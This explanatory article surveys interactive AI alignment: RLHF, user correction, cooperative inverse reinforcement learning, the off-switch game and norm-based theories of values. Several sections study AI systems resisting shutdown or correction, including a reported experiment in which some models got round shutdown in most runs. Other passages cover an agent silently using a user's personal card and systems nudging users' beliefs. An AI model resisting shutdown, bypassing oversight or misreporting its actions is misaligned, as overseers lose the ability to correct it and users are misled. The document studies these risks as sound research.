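# Aligning AI through ongoing interaction, human correction and social simulation

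## What it means to align AI through interaction

AI alignment means making an AI system behave in line with what people want or value. Developers usually decide what that behaviour should be before release, by writing rules or collecting human judgements of sample answers, and train the system to match. Interactive approaches leave part of that decision open. Users correct the system as they go, groups agree on what is acceptable in their own setting, or researchers let simulated communities try out norms and learn from what happens.

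Suppose a developer gives a chatbot the rule "be courteous", and it opens its answer to a teenager with "Dear Sir". The greeting follows the rule but doesn't suit the reader. The teenager writes back, "I'm fifteen, just talk normally", and the next answer drops the formality. The greeting is a real example from *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), a study of misfits between a conversational agent's answers and values such as courtesy and truthfulness.

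The developer's rule is a fixed specification, meaning a goal, rule set or reward that is settled before deployment and not revised through use. The teenager's reply is a correction, meaning any human signal that a system's behaviour was wrong or should change, from a rejected proposal to a follow-up message. The reply reflects a norm, a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and enforce. Here the norm is that people don't write to a fifteen-year-old as formally as they would to a bank manager. Courtesy is a situated value, one whose practical meaning depends on the people, place and task. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) similarly points out that answers to an abstract questionnaire do not fully determine how people interpret or rank values in a specific situation. The diary study in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026)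 describes misalignment in this everyday sense as moments when a response "didn't quite fit the situation".

The chatbot's policy is the rule or trained model that determines what it does in each circumstance, in this case a language model that turns a message into a reply. Developers commonly shape the policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate sample outputs or pick the better of two, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training then adjusts the policy until its outputs score well. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write the target as

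$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\hat{r}(x, y)\right]$$

where *x* is a prompt from a dataset *D*, *y* is the answer that the policy *π* produces, and *r̂* is the reward model's estimate of how people would judge that answer. Human preferences enter once, through the ratings. If the raters liked formal openings, the teenager gets a formal opening.

### Why a written specification leaves gaps

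OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its behaviour rules, like a constitution, cannot anticipate every case, and that many rare cases appear only when a model is used at scale. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also acknowledges this limit and warns that following a rule rigidly can turn out badly where the rule no longer serves its purpose. Cases that the rules don't anticipate can arise in ordinary tasks. In the study that recorded "Dear Sir", the agent also quoted a salary range that was accurate for workers under a collective agreement but misleading for anyone else.

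Specifications can also fail because their value words are vague. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person supports the factory and another opposes it, both appealing to the good of the community. An instruction to benefit the community therefore doesn't determine what an AI system should do about the factory.

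Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tried to measure how much room for interpretation such wording leaves. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values, had language models write user requests in which the two values in each pair conflict, and gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The twelve models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

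That count alone is weak evidence, because the researchers built every scenario to force a clash and the four companies do not train their models to follow a shared specification. Two narrower results are stronger evidence. Five of the models came from OpenAI and shared one published specification. When Zhang and colleagues sampled scenarios on which these five disagreed strongly, the judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in 5.1% of cases, against 1.1% for scenarios drawn at random. The judges were three language models given the full specification, and they often disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement may be error by the judges, though Zhang and colleagues traced much of it to different readings of the principles.

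*Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that annotators and training algorithms end up resolving conflicts between principles when the specification doesn't. The ranking of outputs therefore contains choices that nobody wrote into the specification.

Values also change, and at very different speeds. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three timescales. A care robot may need to behave differently with a patient and with the patient's family, and to switch in the time it takes to walk between two rooms. A social media user who once wanted entertainment might decide to protect their mental health, and a recommender that served them well before would now work against their new goal. Over centuries, societies keep the idea of honour but stop accepting duels as a way to defend it.

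Even a developer with perfect foresight would still have to find out what people value. McKinlay and colleagues report that people struggle to express values outside concrete examples and cannot mentally compare enough scenarios to cover every eventuality. This is probably the best practical argument for correction. The teenager could hardly have written a rule about forms of address beforehand, but recognised a bad one at once.

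A fixed specification is an idealisation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) call the Model Spec a "living document" and list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. In October 2026 the company reorganised the whole text around five values and added guidance on context, memory and personalisation, according to the release note reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The approaches therefore differ mainly in who starts a revision and how fast it takes effect. Written rules also have advantages that correction lacks. Anthropic says they make violations easier to identify and manipulation harder. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate the boundaries and the model would end up drawing them.

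Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules and denies that good values are "a fixed set". A model with trained judgement may well greet the teenager properly the first time. But the developer still instilled that judgement in training, and it becomes interactive only if the people the model serves can change it.

### Who corrects, and where a correction takes effect

Interactive methods fall into three families, according to who supplies the judgement. In the first, one person corrects one system. Much of this work is based on the theory of assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. In the second, several people reach a situated consensus, an agreement on what counts as acceptable in a particular setting. The case for this approach draws on social theories that treat norms as products of shared practice. In the third, AI agents take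 the place of people and interact under given rules in a simulated society. Researchers use the outcome to train a model or to see which norms become established.

Most of the articles that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed looked only at alignment between two agents, but one person's correction cannot settle a matter that affects many people. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a city's land-use plan. Residents, developers and advocacy groups want incompatible things, and the planner redrafts the plan after they have negotiated. No single participant's feedback would have produced the final plan. Every method of combining views favours some stakeholders over others, and choosing the method is itself a value judgement. The concern with simulated societies is that the agents are not the people who will have to live with the resulting norms.

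A correction can take effect in three places, and the differences matter to the person who makes it. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a traveller who asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight from New York to the Washington area. The agent proposes LaGuardia, the closer airport. The traveller replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least 100 dollars.

That reply may affect only the current conversation. It is added to the text the model reads before answering again, so it changes the next proposal without changing the model, and its effect ends with the booking.

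The agent may instead save the reply to stored memory, a record outside the model that it consults in later sessions. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoubleAgents*, built such a system for coordination tasks such as organising a seminar. The user rehearses with simulated personas, reviews the agent's plans and handles the awkward cases. The corrected instructions, email templates and stopping points carry over to future tasks. But stored replies can also turn an exception into a routine. Long and Chilton describe a traveller who lets the agent charge a personal card just once when the company payment account is unavailable. If the agent keeps proposing that card and the traveller keeps accepting, the traveller will go on paying the employer's expenses up front.

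Finally, a developer can combine the reply with thousands of others and train the model on them. This changes its weights, the numerical parameters that shape its behaviour for everyone who uses it. One traveller's trade-off then affects strangers who would rather pay for the shorter taxi ride.

Users can easily mistake one of these outcomes for another, for instance by expecting an agent to remember a preference it never saved. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent state the scope of each correction, such as "this booking only".

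RLHF done once before release is a borderline case of alignment through interaction. It relies on human judgement, and a rater's low score is a correction in the broad sense. But the raters are not the people involved when the model is later used, they judge outputs one at a time, and after release users' messages cannot change the reward model or the weights. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, class it as "non-interactive". *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) groups it with Constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles, and DPO, which trains on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In all three, alignment is something developers do to the model. Repeating RLHF with feedback from live users does count as alignment through interaction, because users' corrections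 then reach the weights, though slowly.

### How the idea developed

Terry and colleagues, who first circulated their account in 2023, started from a change in how people use computers. With older software the user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas with generative AI the user describes an outcome and the system works out how to produce it. The user and the system then have three things to agree on, which the account illustrates with a request to "write a TODO app". Specification alignment concerns what to do. The assistant answers the request with a fuller description, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items, and the user can amend it. Process alignment concerns how to do it, including which libraries and coding style the assistant will use. Evaluation alignment concerns whether the user can verify and understand the result, perhaps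 by running the code in an isolated test environment.

The distinctions help identify failures that a score for correct answers would miss. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, an agent books the right flight but silently substitutes the user's personal card for an expired company account, and reports only that the flight is booked. The user gets the requested outcome, but process alignment has failed. However, Terry and colleagues offer a conceptual framework with case studies of existing systems, and deliberately exclude deceptive AI and systems that exploit loopholes in their goals. They assume a user with a specific task and a system that is at least trying to do it.

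In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) extended the idea of alignment from a single exchange to a long relationship. They reviewed more than 400 papers, most published between 2019 and January 2024, and objected that much of the field treats alignment as static and one-way. Their framework has two directions. Aligning AI to humans covers the familiar work of building human specifications into training and customisation. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticise, collaborate with and adapt to AI systems.

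"Aligning humans to AI" is intended more to help people notice when a system goes wrong, which is easier if they understand it, than to make them give way to machines, as the phrase might suggest. But adaptation can also go badly. At the extreme, it can lead to value lock-in, in which people's values stop adapting because the systems around them reinforce the old ones. Long and Chilton add adaptation over time and recalibration of users' trust to the three forms of interactive alignment. They sensibly count a change in the user as an improvement only if it brings the user's expectations closer to what the system can do.

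McKinlay and colleagues built the emphasis on change into a definition in their review, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in March 2026. They define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that puts abstract values into practice in diverse contexts, within the cognitive limits of both sides and amid conflicting demands from different groups. The process moves back and forth between two stages. In identification and operationalisation, people express values and the system turns them into something it can act on. In calibration, people and systems detect misalignment and correct it. They argue that without calibration, an aligned system will inevitably drift out of alignment. Their search of English-language computer science literature up to November 2023 returned 734 papers. With additions from bibliographies, one person coded the abstracts,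 introductions and conclusions of 172 articles, and 85 of those in full. The definition synthesises how researchers think about the problem, but it is not evidence that continual correction works better.

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. Their example is a programmer who at first accepts an AI assistant's suggestions quickly, grows cautious after some wrong ones, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. What the programmer wants from the assistant depends on what has already passed between them. The authors therefore replace the score for a single answer with a sum over the whole course of the work:

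$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{*}\!\left(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI};\, \tau_{<t}\right)\right]$$

At each step *t*, the reward *r\** depends on the context *x*, the human's action, the AI's action, and the history *τ* up to that point. Under this objective, a clarifying question can score higher than a finished answer if it leads to correct and maintainable code later, even if it would lose to that answer in a side-by-side comparison.

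The formula defines a goal but not a way to reach it. Nobody observes *r\** directly, and judging months of joint work is far harder than picking the better of two replies. Chen and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from 43 institutions. The participants most often named the lack of a theory of human-AI interaction as the obstacle. They also said that companies keep interaction data private and that there are too few long-term studies.

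Chen and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that snapshot evaluation scales and reproduces well, and they agree that it should continue alongside their approach. The second is that good teamwork is a matter of workflow design, not alignment. They answer that a model's behaviour itself changes what users check and delegate. The third objection, about safety, is harder to answer. A system rewarded for long-run outcomes might withhold information or nudge a user's beliefs because doing so improves the result. They treat this danger as a reason to study the problem, but their objective contains no safeguard against it, because the system can raise its reward by influencing the human's actions.

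## Formal models of a machine that learns values from a cooperating person

Chen and colleagues' objective depends on a reward that nobody observes directly. In an assistance game, however, the human knows the reward, and the machine must infer it from the human's actions while acting on the human's behalf.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard form. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers which reward function would make a person's observed behaviour optimal. This method has two flaws as a route to alignment. First, a machine that watched a person make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward would end up wanting coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the machine the permanent goal of maximising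 the person's reward. Second, and harder to fix, the method assumes that the person performs the task efficiently, as if no machine were there. Someone who simply makes coffee efficiently teaches the machine less than someone who explains the steps and points out where the spare coffee is.

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game allows for teaching. Formally it is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

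Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a human and a machine that make office supplies. The machine doesn't know how much the human values paperclips compared with staples.

- *S* is the set of world states. Here a state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns, and the round.
- *A^H* and *A^R* are the actions open to the human and the machine. The human can make two items in any combination. The machine can make 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.
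- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- *Θ* is the set of possible reward parameters. Here *θ* is a number from 0 to 1, the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. Only the human sees *θ*.
- *R* is the reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and *θ*. Both players receive the same reward.
- *P*₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of *θ*. Both players know it, so it serves as the machine's initial belief.
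- *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The human has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn because they share *R*, although the definition requires neither. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. But the machine moves next, and it would interpret two staples as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the machine would do so only at exactly 0.5.

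Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with demonstrations chosen to teach, using a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The machine learned more from the demonstrations chosen to teach. However, the demonstrators were algorithms, so the result doesn't establish that people teach this way.

Games in which two players hold different information are extremely hard to solve in general. CIRL games are easier because *θ* is the only thing the human knows and the machine doesn't. A CIRL game can therefore be turned into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker acts with some information hidden from it. Here the decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not *θ*. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the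 human a rule that lists what to do for every possible *θ*. The human follows the rule, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update the probability of each *θ*. An optimal machine needs to keep track of only the current state and its probabilities for *θ*.

The reduction assumes that human and machine choose their policies together before the human learns *θ*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". POMDPs are also hard to solve. In July 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient methods that provably learn to play repeated assistance games well. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless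 a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a learning algorithm as well, which no ordinary user will do. It allows the human's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to the machine's behaviour.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then asked, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whether such a machine would let people turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper reduces the question to a single decision.

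The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It can act without consulting the human, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0. The human knows *U*, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it.

For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A human who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to the human yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Deferring is best because the human's choice is based on information that the machine lacks.

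In general, let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The machine's incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where the first term is the value of deferring and the second is the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a faultless human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

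Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*), or 6 − 6*e*. A bad one goes ahead with probability *e* and contributes −0.4 × 20 × *e*, or −8*e*. Deferring therefore yields 6 − 14*e*, which beats switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, about 43%. At *e* = 0.5, the human's choice is no more informative than a coin flip, and deferring yields −1, midway between acting and switching off.

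By contrast, if a machine is certain the action is worth +10, its expected reward is 10 if it acts and 10(1 − *e*) if it defers to a human who errs with probability *e*. Deferring therefore loses 10*e*. If the human is wrong once in a hundred times, the loss is only 0.1, but a machine that maximises expected reward will still bypass them. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a machine that is certain and mistaken makes the same calculation, and so also bypasses the human.

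Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, rather than simplifying to a constant error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a person who has several utility functions in mind and cannot always say which of two outcomes is better.

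A machine that is less confident than the evidence warrants keeps asking about things it could have done properly, or proposes the wrong action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine extremely unsure. Its uncertainty has to be accurate, and most of the objections concern whether anyone can make it so.

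### When the machine's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the machine starts from a correct description of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky path is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign and the machine computes 2 + 52*θ* instead. By that formula the risky path is always worth at least 2, so no instruction can change the machine's choice. In 5% of games the error occurs and *θ* = 1, so the machine takes a path worth −50. These games lower the average by 2.5, which is more than the remaining games add.

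Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. The machine is still uncertain about *θ*, but its uncertainty doesn't cover the error in its formula. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, the human can secure an average of 0.9, but the average turns negative again if the machine can find a way around the button. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system and that the machine has no incentive to remove. The paper doesn't solve the problem of how to eliminate that incentive.

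The machine's model of the human can also mislead it without any bug. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes, which can be called A and B. At one point, building A requires the next block to go at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. The robot gives A a probability of 0.3 and assumes that the person acts like a lone expert. The person wants A and places a block at the side. An expert who wanted A would always do that, and an expert who wanted B would do it half the time, so the probability of A rises to

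$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

The robot still favours B and finishes it. Placing the block on top would also have led to B, so the person could not have stopped the robot. The robot is incorrigible here (people cannot correct it), even though the person made no mistake and the robot's mathematics was sound.

The remedy follows from the original CIRL argument about teaching. If the robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood, it can reason that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, which fits only B, so a block at the side suggests A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution when every goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others. They add that such a robot responds more strongly to people's actions even if its model of them is inaccurate. This reasoning works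 well for one kind of wrong model, but it wouldn't correct Carey's reversed sign.

The off-switch proof also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption in an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

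If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So even a machine that shares the human's goal exactly and serves a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the switch. Giving the human more information can also make the machine defer less. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal solution in which the human makes every decision, so explaining a proposed action matters for control.

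### Fully updated deference

Suppose, in the worked example, that the machine's model is sound and the human errs one time in ten. If *p* is the probability that the action is worth +10, deferring has an expected value of 11*p* − 2 and acting has an expected value of 30*p* − 20. The machine defers at *p* = 0.6, but it acts without asking once *p* exceeds 18/19, about 95%. As the machine learns from corrections, it therefore gets closer to the point where it stops accepting them.

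Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this objection, which he calls "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument and a short exchange with Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind CIRL. Yudkowsky points out that the machine has an option the game leaves out, which is to refuse to shut down, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue whatever goal it has arrived at. Because of this option, a machine that foresees it will protect itself now.

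Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged the gap in the original paper. In their game the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about *U*, and they noted that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the worked example, a machine that could learn *U* for certain, without the human and without losing any utility, would act only when the action was good and earn 6. Deferring earns 6 − 14*e*, so the machine would prefer to investigate on its own if the human ever made mistakes.

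Russell answers that waiting and observing is an action, which the machine should propose like any other. The machine has reason to ask first unless waiting is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case nobody has reason to object. He also argues that a machine could become sure of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero at the start. If they left out the true goal but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the attainable value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

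Yudkowsky replies that the machine will stop asking, even if it isn't certain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to end up far from human values, so he doesn't think the 0.1% case is the relevant one.

The two largely agree about what happens under each assumption. If the machine's beliefs end up close to what people want, losing its incentive to leave the switch working does little harm. If its beliefs settle on something badly wrong, the switch stops working when people need it. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the machine could acquire an uncorrectably wrong model of human values. In Carey's toy problem, a reversed sign is enough to produce one. Uncertainty about goals therefore looks more useful as protection during learning than as a permanent guarantee of control.

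### Whether behaviour reveals values

Russell's reply requires that the evidence eventually lead to the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot ensure this, however much the machine observes.

In the off-switch game, what a machine learns when the human allows its action depends on the error rate it has to assume for the human. Suppose the machine initially gives the action a 0.6 probability of being good. If it assumes the human never errs, it becomes certain that the action is good. If it assumes an error rate of one half, it learns nothing and the probability stays at 0.6. If it assumes the human is always wrong, it becomes certain that the action is bad.

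Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of a person's rationality, bias and confusion. Many different pairs produce identical behaviour. The same actions could come from a person who is good at getting what they want, one who wants nothing and would act that way regardless, or one who wants the exact opposite and is perfectly incompetent at getting it. They prove this for a machine that already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data on behaviour cannot show which pair is correct.

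Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when faced with such ambiguity, makes matters worse here because the absurd pairs are among the simplest. "This person wants whatever they do" takes few words to state, whereas a realistic account has to describe human biases in detail. A realistic account also has a mirror image, with the reward reversed, that is about equally complex. The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the rest because it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language for measuring complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these results "semi-formal".

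These models assume that the machine knows how behaviour relates to values. Armstrong and Mindermann propose supplying this knowledge through what they call normative assumptions, such as which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share such assumptions. But somebody has to write these assumptions down before learning starts, which brings a fixed specification back into a method that was meant to do without one.

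Russell thinks the exercise is still useful despite this. He argues that someone who can't take the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head makes real progress by writing down a procedure that does it. Yudkowsky accepts that a correct procedure for learning human values would be much simpler than a list of those values, but denies that anyone has such a procedure.

### From the theorem to a working system

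The off-switch theorem is a counterexample to the claim that any capable, goal-directed machine must resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses it against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved that under six conditions an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown whenever it expects better results from staying on. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end in disaster, and an agent that takes this into account may prefer to comply.

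That reply itself assumes that the agent cares about what people want and treats the request as informative. Neth (2025) observes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences. Theorems on both sides of the argument establish what follows from a set of assumptions, but not that a particular system satisfies them.

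Most deployed assistants were not built to fit these formal models. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF does not encourage a model to maintain uncertainty about a user's goals. Their own system maintains this uncertainty in a Minecraft building task, but they stress the need for an accurate model of the human. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to build such uncertainty into a neural network by ordinary training. Russell answers that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that engineers can program directly.

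How current models respond to shutdown also depends on the wording of the prompt, which no term in the off-switch game represents. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models partway through a series of maths problems that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The experiment tested older models on a single harmless task.

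*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes openness to correction a value in its own right instead of deriving deference from uncertainty. It proves that being correctable and being beneficial are logically independent, so a designer has to secure each separately. Its guarantee is exact for a single round, but over many rounds it only limits the probability of failure, and that limit depends on how accurately the machine has learned the safety values and how well it plans.

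All these off-switch models contain one human, or represent humanity as a single person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their human could represent all of humanity, and they leave adding a second person to future work. If two people at the switch want different things, *U* no longer has a single value for the machine to learn.

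## Theories that locate values in social practice

If the two people at the off switch want different things, a designer can try to combine their preferences. Some researchers in law, economics and AI would start instead from the shared standards by which groups judge conduct. Together, their work supports an argument for situated consensus:

1. What counts as acceptable varies from one setting to another.
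2. Groups settle what is acceptable and enforce it.
3. No document captures the result fully.
4. An AI system must therefore read the norms of its setting as they develop, and follow them.

Different researchers supply different steps, and some of them doubt that the people in a setting ever really agree.

### Acceptable conduct varies

People who share a value can still differ about what it requires. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues describe three kinds of variation in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024). People interpret a value differently, so a remark that blames immigrants for every problem is hate speech to one group and political opinion to another. The same value also calls for different actions in different settings. If fairness means protecting the worst-off, a lender should mainly avoid approving loans that people can't repay, while a hospital should mainly avoid missing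 diagnoses. Finally, people rank values differently, for instance when free speech conflicts with protection from abuse.

Arzberger and colleagues use this variation to criticise RLHF, which records the answer a rater preferred but not the reason or the circumstances. They imagine a rater under acute stress who asks a model for advice and prefers a sympathetic answer to a practical one. The reward model learns that sympathy is better in general, and later users who want a plan get comfort instead. Raters may also differ from users as a group. In one OpenAI project, half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and in one Anthropic project, 68% were white. Agreement between raters in such projects ranged from 63% to 77%, and training a single reward model on their choices hides these differences.

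The figures come from projects published between 2020 and 2022. Raters can disagree because they were careless or the options were close, as well as because their values differ. The stressed rater is hypothetical. The critique shows that RLHF discards information about the situation, but not how much harm this does.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a comedy-writing assistant may swear, but an app for kindergarten teachers should not. They argue that a model built to suit every audience ends up talking like a corporate customer service representative, and they would prefer many systems that communities can customise.

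Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, developed the view further by comparing society to a patchwork quilt of communities with lasting differences. An obvious objection is that some conduct seems wrong everywhere. In an online discussion of the paper, a sympathetic reader could not reconcile its view with the conviction that some practices are atrocities, which people should oppose even where a community considers them essential to its culture.

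Leibo and colleagues reject the view that any practice is acceptable, because even societies that tolerate many ways of life depend on widely shared procedures and on condemning acts such as war crimes. But they defend these standards as useful for living together, not as timeless truths. That defense won't satisfy someone who thinks torture would be wrong even if it kept the peace.

Arzberger and colleagues avoid the problem by grounding situated values in an underlying ethical theory, such as the utilitarian principle of producing the greatest happiness. On that view, the principle stays the same, but what it requires depends on the setting. Variation across settings is therefore compatible with universal ethics, and the case for consensus must rest on the claim that groups decide what is acceptable.

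### Groups settle what is acceptable

In the theory of appropriateness, a behaviour is a norm when people across a society conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Sanctions are the signs of this approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. Norms can be explicit, such as laws and proverbs, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise implicit norms but can't state them precisely.

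Leibo and colleagues treat preferences as a product of social life, whereas economists usually take them as given and ask how people pursue them. In their model, people decide by pattern completion. The brain combines memories with the present situation and produces a likely continuation, much as a language model continues a text. For example, someone who grows up going to rock concerts comes to think of themselves as a rock fan, and so chooses rock when deciding what music to play.

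Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that when a group cares about a choice, a person's preference results from predicting how the community will respond. If so, the ratings in RLHF and the human's reward in an assistance game are partly effects of norms. A system that learned only the preferences would miss the norms that helped produce them and could go wrong when those norms changed.

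Some critics reject this starting point. One argued in the discussion of the quilt paper that values are free parameters, so a rational person can have any values. On this view, people's values differ, nobody needs to seek agreement, and an AI system could act where people's values happen to coincide. One of the paper's authors replied that preferences change with institutions, so a theory should explain them instead of assuming them. The author also argued that people can't tell from inside a culture which of their values outsiders share, so any practical attempt to find the overlap would reflect the culture of whoever made it.

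That difficulty is real, but anyone trying to identify a group's norms faces it equally. Another commenter pointed out that biology shapes values too. The reply was that every theory leaves something out and that this one is more useful than the standard model of rational choice. That may be so, but if norms explain only part of what people want, asking individuals still reveals things that observing the group doesn't.

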